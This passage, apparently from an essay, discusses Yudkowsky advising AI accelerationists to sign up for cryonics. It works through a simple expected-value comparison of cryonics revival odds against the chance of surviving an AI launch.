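Yudkowsky still recommends cryonics to at least one group, people who want to press ahead with AI. According to the LessWrong thread, he told some of them on Twitter that signing up for cryonics is better than "immanentizing the eschaton", or trying to force paradise into existence. One of them had admitted that there was only a small chance that AI would spare us and cure ageing, but thought the chance of curing ageing without AI was even smaller. By the formula above, a person with 40 years left and a 6 per cent chance of revival is better off without the launch if the chance of surviving it is below about 9 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks that chance is close to zero, so the formula supports his advice. Someone who put it at 20 per cent, and cared only about people alive today, could sign up for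 cryonics and still want the launch.
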